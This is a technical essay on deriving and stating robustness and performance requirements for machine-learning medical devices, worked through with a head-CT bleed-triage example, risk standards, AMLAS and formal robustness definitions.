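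A learned model may not satisfy an invariant on every scan. If the threshold is 0.5 and mirroring a scan moves its score from 0.501 to 0.499, the flag disappears. The team could instead require the flag to stay the same after mirroring for at least 99% of scans. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) presents a tool that turns requirements of this kind into formal logic. But "99% of scans" is meaningful only for a particular population of scans, so the team again has to show that its data represent that population.

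*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a process in which engineers derive safety requirements for the learned component, then derive data requirements and justify them in writing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large AI models to draft requirements from sources such as regulations and incident reports, followed by consistency checks and human review. This could make partial specifications longer and catch omissions, but someone would still have to define terms such as "bleed".

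### Judging the device by its outcomes, as with medicines

Doctors use some medicines without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that patients benefit. Balendran and colleagues point out that black boxes are therefore not new in healthcare. A manufacturer could test the example device in the same way, by assigning some hospitals to use it and others not to, then comparing their patients' outcomes. Nobody would have to define a bleed in terms of pixels or agree on the right answer for each scan.

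This approach measures something that tests of the model alone can miss. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* reports that the device in the study by Savage and colleagues caught 87.8% of bleeds but didn't significantly improve the average time to a finished report (the two averages were 147 and 150 minutes). The result was more encouraging in a small study, *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, where radiologists' average accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points when they had a model's guidance. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different systems and measured different things, but they suggest that a model's benefit depends on how people use it.

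The practical objection is the size of the trial. Suppose that 20% of patients with a bleed die and the example device lowers this to 19%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.19 × 0.81) / (0.20 − 0.19)² ≈ 24,600 patients with a bleed.

If one scan in ten shows a bleed, the trial needs almost half a million scans. Its result would also be an average, so a model that failed on one type of scanner could do harm there while the overall result looked good. The trial would not reveal the cause of the failure.

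Supporters of outcome testing can reply that a trial would need far fewer patients if it measured the time until a radiologist reads the scan, and that monitoring can continue after release. Balendran and colleagues recall that trials of thalidomide had not captured its effects on newborns. The scandal led to the systematic monitoring of medicines after approval, and some researchers now want a similar system for algorithms.

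The comparison with medicines has limits, though. Medicines do have specifications, since manufacturers must control the composition and dose of every batch. A tablet is also the same substance in every hospital, while a model receives different input from different scanners and its effect depends on the staff. A manufacturer may also retrain a model before a long trial of the previous version has finished. Outcome studies can show whether a device helps patients, which a behavioural specification cannot, but they are a poor way to find out which scanners or noise levels the device can tolerate.

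### Devices that answer in free text

Language models make the problem harder because a medical question can have many acceptable answers in different words. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two systems that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. Both received a US designation in 2026 meant to speed up development and review, but it does not permit sale. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that open-ended inputs and variable outputs also make it harder to confine a device to its intended use.

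In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper outlining a "competency assessment" inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated, rather than by how medicines are assessed (FDA, 2026). It would begin with benchmark tests, followed by confirmation in clinical settings. According to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, the tests might examine whether a device recognises urgent situations, stays within its purpose and explains uncertainty. Criteria like these are a partial specification in words, because they rule out some answers without prescribing a single correct one.

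Checking such criteria still takes judgement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians decided whether a language model's answer met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Differences between criteria explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement, so better wording alone would probably not help much. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test writers can remove some disagreement by supplying the missing facts, but missing context and ambiguity together explained only about 3% of the variation.

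The analogy with doctors also has a weakness. An examiner who sees a candidate handle one case well can reasonably expect the candidate to handle similar cases, but it is uncertain whether a learned model would. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported that FDA's paper, which sets no requirements, had drawn hundreds of comments by early November.

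## Deriving a model's requirements from harm to patients

A manufacturer can estimate how often a wrong output would hurt a patient and decide how much of that harm is tolerable, even though nobody can write down the correct output for every head CT scan. Medical device makers already do this through risk analysis. With a learned model, the hard part is turning the result into a number that a tester can check, such as an allowed loss of sensitivity.

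### Risk analysis under ISO 14971

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the procedure in ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices*. The current edition dates from 2019, and ISO confirmed it in March 2025. The standard defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and a *hazardous situation* is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity.

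The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, notes that wrong information often causes confusion in risk analysis because it is only one link in the chain of causes that leads to harm. In the example device, unusual scanner noise might push the model's score below the threshold, so the scan is not flagged and stays in the ordinary queue. The hazard is a delayed diagnosis, the hazardous situation is a bleeding patient waiting in that queue, and the harm is brain damage that earlier treatment would have prevented.

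*Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* (Haimerl and Reich, 2025) gives the probability of harm as the product *p*₁ × *p*₂, where *p*₁ is the probability of the hazardous situation and *p*₂ is the probability that it leads to harm. Suppose that 5% of scans show a bleed, the model misses 5% of those bleeds, and 4% of the misses lead to harm. Then *p*₁ is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 per scan, *p*₂ is 0.04, and harm occurs about once in 10,000 scans.

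Manufacturers usually rate severity in words, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", and enter each risk in a matrix of probability against severity. ISO 14971 requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels. Haimerl and Reich reproduce a typical probability scale, on which "probable" runs from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000. The example device is at the bottom of that range, at 1 in 10,000. If it missed 20% of bleeds instead of 5%, the probability of harm would quadruple to 4 in 10,000 but still be "probable". Because the risk would stay in the same box, the matrix is too coarse for deriving a tolerance.

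A per-scan average can also hide poor performance on one type of scanner. This fault is systematic rather than random because it affects every patient scanned on that type. ISO (2020), a general guide to the standard, treats systematic faults separately and also advises on risks whose probability nobody can estimate.

Failure mode and effects analysis, another common method, adds a score for how hard a failure is to detect. In a simplified example, *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives a "non-robust model" 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection. The product is 240, twice that of any other failure in the paper's table. These scores are judgements, but the high detection score seems right because a missing flag looks the same as a correct decision not to flag.

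The manufacturer must control any unacceptable risk. Höss and colleagues describe the standard's order of preference: a safer design, then protective measures, then safety information for users. For the example device, these could be training on scans from the difficult scanner, a check that makes the device show "Cannot assess" for scans from untested scanners, and a list of tested scanners in the manual. The manufacturer must also check that a control does not create new risks. For example, a device that rejects all scans from one scanner will not flag any of the bleeds on them.

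### What ISO added for machine learning in 2026

ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, *Medical devices* (2026), on 17 June 2026. According to its introduction, reproduced in Certifico's *ISO/TS 24971-2:2026* (2026), the document applies ISO 14971 to devices with learned models without adding a new process or new requirements. It does not cover devices that use large language models or generative AI.

The most important advice for robustness requirements is to set acceptance criteria early. IMDRF and ISO both advise this, and ISO specifies doing so during concept development, so that test results cannot influence the criteria. An earlier draft, ISO (2025), gave the same advice without the reason. The published introduction also distinguishes acceptance criteria from criteria for risk acceptability. For example, "No more than 0.2 extra harms a year" is a criterion for risk acceptability, while "The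 upper confidence limit for the loss of sensitivity is at most 5 points" is an acceptance criterion. Someone has to show that meeting the acceptance criterion is enough to meet the criterion for risk acceptability.

Deriving requirements from harm to patients takes several kinds of knowledge. In its final draft, ISO (2026) recommended a team that includes people who understand model development, software testing, usability and the clinical workflow. A machine-learning engineer can measure a model's sensitivity but is unlikely to know how often a late reading injures a patient.

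The specification gives little quantitative guidance. NSF, which advises manufacturers, praises the specification's 15-row table of example hazards, harms and possible controls in its review, *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). But NSF adds that the specification identifies what can go wrong and rarely covers how large a problem must be to matter or how to measure it. For example, it mentions sample size and the reliability of labels without giving a method for assessing either.

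### A harm calculation for the example device

Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 scans a year through the example device and, as in the calculation above, 5% show a bleed. With a sensitivity of 0.95, the device misses 25 of the 500 bleeds. If 4% of these misses lead to harm, they cause one harm a year.

Now the hospital buys a scanner that takes a fifth of all scans, and sensitivity on it is only 0.80.

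| On the new scanner, per year | Sensitivity 0.95 | Sensitivity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Missed flags | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Harms | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Extra harms | – | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A test on all the hospital's scans together could easily miss this. Overall sensitivity would fall by only 3 points, from 0.95 to 0.92, even though sensitivity on the new scanner's images has fallen by 15 points.

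To get a requirement, the team works backwards from the number of extra harms it is prepared to accept. Let *N* be the number of scans a year, *b* the share with a bleed, *q* the share affected by the variation, *h* the probability that a missed flag causes harm, and *B* the extra harms allowed. The largest permissible drop in sensitivity is

Δ = *B* / (*N* × *b* × *q* × *h*) = 0.2 / (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.04) = 0.05

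The requirement is then that sensitivity on the new scanner shall be no more than 5 percentage points below 0.95.

The least certain input is probably *h*. The permissible drop is 2.5 points if 8% of missed flags cause harm and 10 points if 2% do. The team also has to divide the total harm it allows among its requirements. If a third of scans had the lower dose, the 3-point tolerance in the earlier noise requirement would permit another 0.2 harms a year, bringing the total for the two requirements to 0.4. Across 500 similar hospitals, 0.2 extra harms a year at each would add up to 100 a year.

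A limit on total harm can also be unfair to small groups. If the new scanner took only 1% of scans, the formula would give Δ = 1, and the device could miss every bleed in that scanner's images and still meet the limit. The team therefore needs to limit each patient's risk as well. In the table, a patient with a bleed faces a 0.2% risk of harm from a missed flag at a sensitivity of 0.95, 0.4% at 0.90 and 0.8% at 0.80.

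The risk analysis should state whether it compares the device with its own normal performance or with a hospital that has no device, since the two can lead to different tolerances. Compared with having no device, a missed flag could be seen as harmless, because the radiologist still reads the scan in its ordinary turn. If the same 4% applied to every bleed that waits its turn, the new scanner's patients would suffer four harms a year without the device and 0.8 with it, even at the lower sensitivity. On this view, the hospital has lost part of a benefit. But the device also makes unflagged scans wait longer, because with a specificity of 90% it moves about 1,425 scans a year to the top of the queue, 950 of them without a bleed. Radiologists may also read unflagged scans with less urgency.

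### The requirements stage of AMLAS

The best-known general method for deriving a model's requirements from potential harm is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It divides the work into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage contributes to an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence attached to each claim. The full process involves a lot of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, counts 34 pieces.

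AMLAS derives a model's requirements from the system's safety needs in two steps. In the scoping stage, engineers decide what the whole component must do for the system to be safe, without mentioning machine learning or any metric. For a self-driving car, the component might have to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. The requirements stage turns this into something a model developer can measure. Here, the box that the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS always bases these requirements on the model's performance and robustness.

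Hawkins and colleagues also use cancer screening as an example. The requirements for a screening model would probably include rates of true and false positives. The required rates depend on how well human experts do the same task and how closely a clinician checks the model's output. Independent checking can allow a less strict requirement, but engineers should account for people's tendency to trust automated results too readily. For the example device, "scans with a bleed shall not wait in the ordinary queue" would belong to the first step and the 5-point limit to the second.

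The team then validates the model's requirements against the component's requirements, the design of the system and its operating environment, and records the argument that they are valid. AMLAS assumes that the component's requirements are correct and leaves the proof to the assurance case for the whole system. If a hospital has underestimated the harm from late readings, a team could follow the requirements stage correctly and still set too loose a limit.

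AMLAS is iterative, and a failed test may lead the team to reconsider the requirements. This is hard to reconcile with ISO's advice to set acceptance criteria at the start. A reasonable compromise would be to relax a criterion only for a reason unrelated to the model's score, such as new evidence that the hospital reads every scan within ten minutes, and then test again on fresh data.

### The York lane-detection study

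AMLAS does not prescribe how to write the requirements or calculate the thresholds. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) attempt both for a car that keeps itself centred in its lane on a US highway. A learned model finds the lane markings in camera images, and ordinary software uses them to track the lane and steer.

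| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| System | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | An error of more than 0.66 m in the car's sideways position lasts for at most 143 frames in a row. The permitted probability of failure is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The software does not extrapolate from old detections for more than 0.94 seconds |
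| Learned component | Limits on position errors, false detections, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 and mean squared position error below 0.66 m |

Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of the model's detections that are real. A conventional requirement would state only that the detector shall pass the positions of any visible markings on to the tracking software. Shahbeigi and colleagues consider this inadequate for a learned model, because it leaves out how accurate the positions must be, how often the model may fail and under what conditions. Their template for the learned component has a slot for each:

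> [context] [condition] [metric] SHALL [relation] [acceptance criteria] [input number] [probability of failure] [confidence]

The input number is the number of frames over which the requirement applies. For the example device, the template could give:

> For each adult emergency scan from the new scanner, when a bleed is present, the score SHALL be at least the flagging threshold, with a failure probability of at most 0.10, at 95% confidence.

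The number of inputs matters a great deal in a car, which can tolerate an error on one frame but not on a long run of them. Most patients in an emergency department have one scan, so a single error can be serious. A glucose predictor is more like the car, because one wrong estimate may do little damage but an hour of them could be dangerous.

The study treats robustness as the same performance requirements applied across different conditions. It divides the operating domain into *partial operating domains*, which differ in at least one attribute. Engineers might start with sunny weather, add rain, and continue until the partial domains together cover everything that affects the model. They leave out attributes that don't affect it, which might include air temperature, but record the omission. Each requirement lists the partial domains in which it applies. AMLAS, by contrast, suggests developing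 performance and robustness requirements separately.

The York approach makes it harder to write a performance requirement without specifying where it has to hold. It does not determine how much extra error is tolerable in rain, and the study calculates thresholds for only one partial domain. A team also has to consider combinations of conditions, because adding "new scanner" and "low dose" as two separate domains does not cover a low-dose scan on the new scanner.

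### Checking the lane-detection thresholds

The accuracy threshold is meant to follow from the limit of 143 frames. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to persist, so they multiply the initial single-frame failure rate *P* by 1.05 with each successive frame. The cumulative failure probability over 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They conclude that *P* must be below 0.027, which requires an accuracy of at least 0.973.

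Read plainly, the assumptions mean that *P* × 1.05¹⁴³ < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since 1.05¹⁴³ is about 1,070, *P* would have to be below 5.6 × 10⁻¹³, or less than one wrong frame in a trillion. The figure of 0.027 appears only if one multiplies 143 growing probabilities together:

*P* × 1.05*P* × 1.05²*P* × … × 1.05¹⁴²*P* = *P*¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

This calculation also fails, because its terms should be probabilities but exceed 1 after about 74 frames, and the last is about 27. Capping every term at 1 makes the calculation coherent, and each term is then the probability that a run of errors continues for another frame. The limit on *P* rises to about 0.24, so an accuracy of 0.76 would be enough. With a growth factor of 1.20 instead of 1.05, the limit would be about 0.07 and the required accuracy 0.93. The required accuracy depends heavily on the growth factor, for which the study gives no evidence.

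Shahbeigi and colleagues derive a threshold of 0.973 but adopt 0.889, which allows 11.1% of frames to be wrong, about four times the derived limit. They say they balanced the derived figure against other safeguards in the car and the results of offline validation, but they show no calculation. Other safeguards can justify a lower threshold. Validation results are a worse reason, because they show how well the model performs rather than how well it must perform to be safe. ISO/TS 24971-2 warns about this kind of influence.

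The other thresholds have similar problems. Those for recall and precision are derived from the limit of 0.027 and from a limit of 0.798 on frames without a detection. The second limit follows from *P*⁹⁴ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which treats frames as independent, with no growth. The limit on position error mixes units because it applies the perception requirement's 0.66 m to a mean squared error, which is in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 m, more than the requirement allows. The matching limit would be (0.66 m)², or about 0.44 m².

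Shahbeigi and colleagues call their guidance preliminary and leave the full derivations to later work. Their levels and template are useful even if the numbers are wrong, but the thresholds are too preliminary to copy.

### What a trace link has to justify

Readers can check these numbers because each link in the study's trace matrix, a table that shows which requirement comes from which, refers to a paragraph meant to justify it. A typical trace matrix doesn't include these justifications. Without them, the link from the accuracy of 0.889 to a component requirement would have looked complete, and readers would have had no way to find the error.

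A link between two requirements is useful if it explains why meeting the lower one is enough to meet the higher one. In the notation *D*, *S* ⊨ *R* from the previous section, it has to justify the "⊨". For the example device, *R* is the limit of 0.2 extra harms a year and *S* is the limit of 5 points on the loss of sensitivity. *D* contains the assumptions that the hospital does 10,000 scans a year, 5% of scans show bleeds, a fifth of scans are done on the new scanner and 4% of missed flags lead to harm. The link should include the calculation and a source for each assumption. If the new scanner later takes half of all scans, an engineer can then see that the permissible loss of sensitivity has shrunk to 2 points.

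The 0.2 needs a justification from outside the calculation. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing such limits on an existing system's performance, established standards or the views of experts and users. The record should show which of these the team used and who agreed to the figure, because a patient might reasonably choose a different one.

### Weighing missed bleeds against false flags

The harm calculation above counts only missed bleeds. Haimerl and Reich include both kinds of error in their medical counterpart to the York study. They first reviewed how 30 papers published between November 2021 and November 2022 evaluated medical classifiers. Only one accounted for the consequences of different errors. The rest used standard measures such as accuracy, which do not reflect how much harm each kind of error does.

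Haimerl and Reich define the expected risk of a classifier as

*w*_FN × *P* × FNR + *w*_FP × *N* × FPR

where *P* and *N* are now the numbers of people with and without the disease, FNR and FPR are the rates of missed cases and false alarms, and the weights *w* express how harmful each error is. The weights have to include the probability *p*₂ that an error leads to harm. Only the ratio of the two parts matters for choosing a threshold:

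*c* = (*w*_FN × *P*) / (*w*_FP × *N*)

When *c* is 1, minimising expected risk is the same as maximising balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The example hospital has 500 scans with a bleed and 9,500 without, so choosing a threshold by balanced accuracy assumes that a missed bleed is 19 times as harmful as a false flag. If a missed bleed is 190 times as harmful, *c* is 10.

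Haimerl and Reich simulated classifiers with invented error curves. They chose the threshold as if *c* were 1 and calculated the expected risk when it was really 10. The risk was up to 196% higher than with the best threshold. That maximum came from the weakest classifier, which would hardly be usable because its best threshold gives a false alarm for about 96% of healthy people. For the strongest classifier, the increase was 98%. According to their formulas, moving its threshold from 0.50 to 0.38 cuts missed cases from 4.1% to 0.8% and raises false alarms from 4.1% to about 15%. When *c* was 2, the wrong threshold increased risk by at most 11%, so rough weights may often be good enough.

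The final formula for "weighted balanced accuracy" is printed with sensitivity and specificity swapped. It should be (specificity + *c* × sensitivity) / (1 + *c*). The printed version gives specificity the most weight when missed cases are most harmful.

Haimerl and Reich acknowledge that the weights can be difficult to determine and suggest that manufacturers could refine them with data collected after release. Fixed weights pose a further problem for a triage device, because the harm from a false flag depends on how many others there are. Suppose a missed bleed counts as 190 false flags and specificity on the new scanner is 90%. Missing 20 bleeds there then counts as 3,800 false flags. Flagging all 2,000 scans from that scanner would add only 1,710, so it scores as less harmful under the formula. But bleeds would then no longer move ahead of the other scans from that scanner, and they would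 wait alongside flagged scans from the rest of the hospital. Fixed weights are better suited to a screening test, where a false alarm mainly affects the person who receives it. The specification for the example device needs a separate limit on false flags, based on how many extra scans the radiologists can read without delaying the urgent ones.

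## Stating what a model must be robust to

A requirement such as "sensitivity shall fall by no more than 5 points" is incomplete unless it also names the changes under which that limit applies. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls these two parts "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The harm analysis shows which kind of performance must stay stable and how far it may fall. The changes the model must withstand depend on the device's use, its data and the type of model. Even "robust to dissimilar inputs" is too vague, because a model may perform well on varied data from its own field and fail completely on data from another.

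### Eight concepts from 274 healthcare studies

The table lists the eight concepts of robustness that Balendran and colleagues found in their review. It sorts them by whether a tester can check the property on the finished model without knowing how the developers trained it.

| Concept | Example for head CT | Concerns mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | Noise, blur, a tilted head | The finished model |
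| Missing data | Some slices are absent | The finished model |
| External data and domain shift | A new hospital or scanner | The finished model |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters a scan to remove the flag | The finished model |
| Label noise | Wrong labels on training scans | Development |
| Imbalanced data | Few training scans show a bleed | Development |
| Feature extraction and selection | The choice of measurements to compute from each image | Development |
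| Model specification and learning | Different training settings produce different models | Development |

Balendran and colleagues sort the concepts by the stage at which the problem arises, so noisy inputs, missing data and label noise all fall under data collection. This helps a developer find a cause, but it is less useful for writing requirements, because noise in a patient's scan matters long after data collection has ended.

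Since one study can cover several concepts, the review counts 526 combinations of medical specialty, type of data, type of model and concept. Input perturbations account for 142 (27%) and imbalanced data for 15 (3%). Attacks appear only in work on deep learning. These counts reflect what researchers have studied, which may differ from what most often harms patients. The review searched databases in March 2023, mostly for the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", so it may have missed work on "stability" or "reliability".

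The four development concepts can still lead to requirements, but these apply to the data or the training process. For example, a manufacturer might require two radiologists to label every training scan. If the training set has too few examples of one kind of bleed, patients are affected only if the finished model is bad at finding that kind, and testing the model against a minimum performance for it would reveal this.

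### Unchanged answers within a small distance

Let *f*(*x*) be the model's score for a scan *x*, and *F*(*x*) the resulting answer, "flag" or "no flag". The form of robustness that mathematicians find easiest to work with is:

For every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε, *F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*)

This means that changing the scan by ε or less must not change the answer. The bars ‖ ‖ stand for a distance, which the requirement has to define. Under the maximum distance, ε limits the change in each brightness value. Under the Euclidean distance, it limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes. If the output is a number, such as a drug dose, the requirement can instead limit how much the output changes: |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ. *Vancomycert* (Sirman et al., 2026) defines robustness this way in a case study of a drug delivery system.

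This form needs no labels. It covers every change within the distance, including changes an attacker might design, and software can sometimes prove that a model satisfies it. Protection against attackers is useful because most deep learning models perform much worse under deliberate changes too small to see, as *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) points out.

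A small ε may not correspond to anything that happens in a hospital. Suppose that ordinary noise in a CT scan has a standard deviation of 5 Hounsfield units (HU), the units of CT brightness. A 30% lower dose then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 3.3 HU (5 × √(1/0.7 − 1)). A slice has 262,144 points, and the largest change at any of them will typically be about 15 HU. A requirement with ε = 1 HU therefore does not cover low-dose scans, because they all change at least one point by more than 1 HU.

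Raising ε to 15 HU would include the noisy scans, but it would also include scans on which the bleed is 15 HU darker and the surrounding brain 15 HU brighter, which makes the bleed disappear. The model would then be required to flag a scan that shows no blood. Using the Euclidean distance doesn't solve this, because the added noise has a length of about 1,700 HU, while erasing a bleed that covers 1,000 points takes a change of only about 950 HU. Movement is even harder to include, because shifting the head by one point can change the brightness at the edge of the skull by hundreds of HU.

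Xian, Baker and colleagues make the same objection in general terms in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (2025). They argue that nothing guarantees that examples within a distance limit are natural enough to reflect reality. A small ε is still reasonable as a requirement against tampering or as a check for extreme sensitivity, but it is a poor substitute for a requirement about dose.

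### Limited loss under named transformations

A requirement can instead name the change. Let *T* be a transformation, such as rotation, and *c* its setting, such as the angle. Then for every *c* in a stated range:

sensitivity on the original scans − sensitivity on the scans *T*_*c*(*x*) ≤ Δ

The transformation needs a definition that a tester can program. *Robustness of Transformer-Based Fluence Map Prediction Under Clinically Realistic Perturbations* (2026), a study of radiotherapy planning, gives one for a patient who lies slightly out of position. The new image at position **r** is the old image at **Rr** + **t**, where **R** is a rotation and **t** is a shift. A tester can simulate thicker slices by averaging neighbouring thin ones. A bleed that is 2 mm thick and 30 HU brighter than the brain is only 12 HU brighter in a 5 mm slice, because it is averaged with 3 mm of brain. This transformation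 can therefore hide small bleeds while barely changing large ones.

The words "for every *c*" matter because the average loss can meet the limit even when the loss under some conditions exceeds it. Suppose a model loses no sensitivity when the head tilts by up to 12° but loses 0.20 between 12° and 15°. If all angles from 0° to 15° are equally common in the test, the average loss is 0.04, which meets a limit of 0.05, even though the device is much less sensitive for patients whose heads tilt by 14°.

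A limit on the loss of sensitivity can also hide changes that cancel out. If noise removes the flag from four scans with a bleed and adds it to four others, sensitivity stays the same although eight answers have changed. A further requirement can limit this:

Pr[*F*(*T*_*c*(*x*)) ≠ *F*(*x*)] ≤ η

Here Pr is the share of scans on which the answer changes and η is the largest share allowed. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, call these two kinds of requirement "correctness-preservation" and "prediction-preservation". A tester can check prediction-preservation on unlabelled scans, which are much easier to obtain, but a stable answer isn't necessarily correct. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies a related probabilistic approach to a standard set of natural image corruptions.

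### A minimum for every group and site

Some variations are differences between groups of patients or hospitals, and nobody can produce them by transforming a scan. For these, a requirement can set a minimum *m* for every group *g* on a list:

sensitivity in group *g* ≥ *m*, for every *g*

The groups might be hospitals, scanner types or age bands. Another option is to limit the gap between the best and worst groups, which is how Xian and colleagues describe group robustness. Unlike a minimum for each group, a limit on the gap alone can favor a model that is worse for every group. Suppose sensitivity is 0.95 at one hospital and 0.85 at another. A retrained model that scores 0.86 and 0.84 has a much smaller gap but lower sensitivity at both hospitals.

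A model may have low sensitivity in a group even if it handles that group's scans as well as others. One hospital, for example, may see more small bleeds, which are harder to find on any scanner. The requirement should still apply there, because patients whose bleeds are missed wait just as long, but the manufacturer needs to compare bleeds of similar size before attributing the difference to the scanner. Combining attributes such as hospital, age and sex also leaves some groups with too few bleeds for a useful test.

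### Missing inputs

A requirement for missing data has to say which gaps the model must tolerate and what happens with the rest. Let *A* be the list of tolerable gaps:

- If the gap *a* is in *A*, sensitivity on scans with that gap ≥ *m*_*a*.
- If *a* is not in *A*, the device shows "Cannot assess".

For head CT, *A* might include the loss of the two highest slices but exclude any gap in the middle of the brain. The minimum *m* has the subscript *a* because it can differ between gaps.

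Testers often simulate missing data by deleting inputs at random. Balendran and colleagues also found studies of data that were missing for a reason, as medical data often are. For example, confusion can be a symptom of a bleed, and a confused patient may move so much that staff stop the scan early. In such cases, testing with random deletion could make the model look safer than it is.

When the output is a measurement, the requirement can use a tolerance. *EQUIP-RPT* (2026), a framework for evaluating imaging in treatment with radioactive drugs, suggests reporting the probability that an estimate, such as the absorbed dose, stays within a clinically acceptable tolerance when scans are missing or late:

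Pr[|estimate with the gap − reference estimate| ≤ τ] ≥ 1 − α

Late data need a separate requirement. A glucose sensor that sends a 20-minute-old reading gives the model a complete but misleading input, much like the stored pressure value in the infusion pump.

### A required direction of response

Sometimes a team doesn't know the right output but does know which way it should move. If *u* is a dose of insulin and *x* is everything else that a glucose predictor receives, then:

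If *u*′ ≥ *u*, then *f*(*x*, *u*′) ≤ *f*(*x*, *u*)

All else being equal, more insulin must never raise the predicted glucose. This property, called monotonicity, has a basis in physiology. *Optimality of Unconstrained Pulse Inputs to the Bergman Minimal Model* (2017) relies on the same assumption in analyzing equations for glucose and insulin.

A glucose predictor can easily learn from real data that insulin raises glucose, when insulin actually lowers it. People with diabetes inject insulin when they are about to eat or when their glucose is already high, so large doses often come before high readings. A predictor that has learned this pattern may have a low average error. But if a pump uses it to choose doses, a larger dose could raise the predicted glucose, making still more insulin appear necessary.

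Someone who knows the medicine has to specify which way a prediction may move when an input changes. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example that a higher age should not lower the predicted risk of complications from surgery, and notes that the example doesn't come from a physician. The requirement is plausible for adults but wrong for newborns, who face higher risks than older children, so it must also state the range of ages it applies to.

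In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) wrote requirements of this kind for a small neural network that predicts blood glucose (BG) 30 minutes ahead. They trained it on simulated patients, and its typical error was 3.03 mg/dL, far below their limit of 12. But when they checked it against properties such as "Insulin has an inverse effect on the BG value", it violated every property they could check. They concluded that high precision does not show that a model is correct.

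The conclusion is sound, but some of the violations may be due to the formulas. The sentence about insulin became a rule that if any dose in the past hour reaches one threshold, at least one of the six predictions must be below another threshold. The rule doesn't compare two doses, so a model in which insulin raised glucose could pass. A correct model could also fail for a patient whose glucose started very high. Two other sentences, one about the delay before insulin acts and one about when its concentration in the blood peaks, became the same formula, although the network doesn't predict insulin concentration.

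Bagheri and colleagues then narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some properties held. This is reasonable for exploring a model but not for setting acceptance criteria, and they say that physicians are needed to choose thresholds.

### Choosing the ranges

The range a requirement covers can decide whether a model passes. In *Structured Spectral Graph Representation Learning for Multi-label Abnormality Analysis* (2025), a model that finds abnormalities on CT had stable scores up to a noise level of 0.025 and slightly lower scores up to 0.07. Under a strict requirement, this model might pass if the range stopped at 0.025 but fail if it went up to 0.07. The range therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on the test results.

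Equipment data are the most direct source of robustness requirements. CT files usually record the slice thickness and dose settings, so a manufacturer could collect a year of files from several hospitals and choose a range that covers 99% of scans. The device could reject scans outside that range. The study of the U-Net-based model observer similarly calls for defining which inputs an algorithm accepts and testing it against shifts that are likely in practice. However, old files can't show what a hospital's next scanner will produce.

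Clinical knowledge can fill some of the gaps. The radiotherapy study uses shifts of 3 to 5 mm and rotations of 2° to 5° because these approximate the errors that remain after staff position a patient. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) pairs each change to its abdominal CT scans with a likely cause, such as detector noise or a mismatch in resolution, and labels the levels "low" or "moderate". This helps a reader judge whether a change is realistic, but the reader can't tell from a label like "moderate" which CT dose would produce that much noise.

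*MedFM-Robust* (2026) sets five levels of severity by how similar the altered image is to the original, so blur and noise at the same level have roughly comparable visual effects. For CT, it also adds artefacts such as the streaks that metal causes. The levels don't measure how likely each alteration is, so a manufacturer would still have to find out which levels occur in hospitals.

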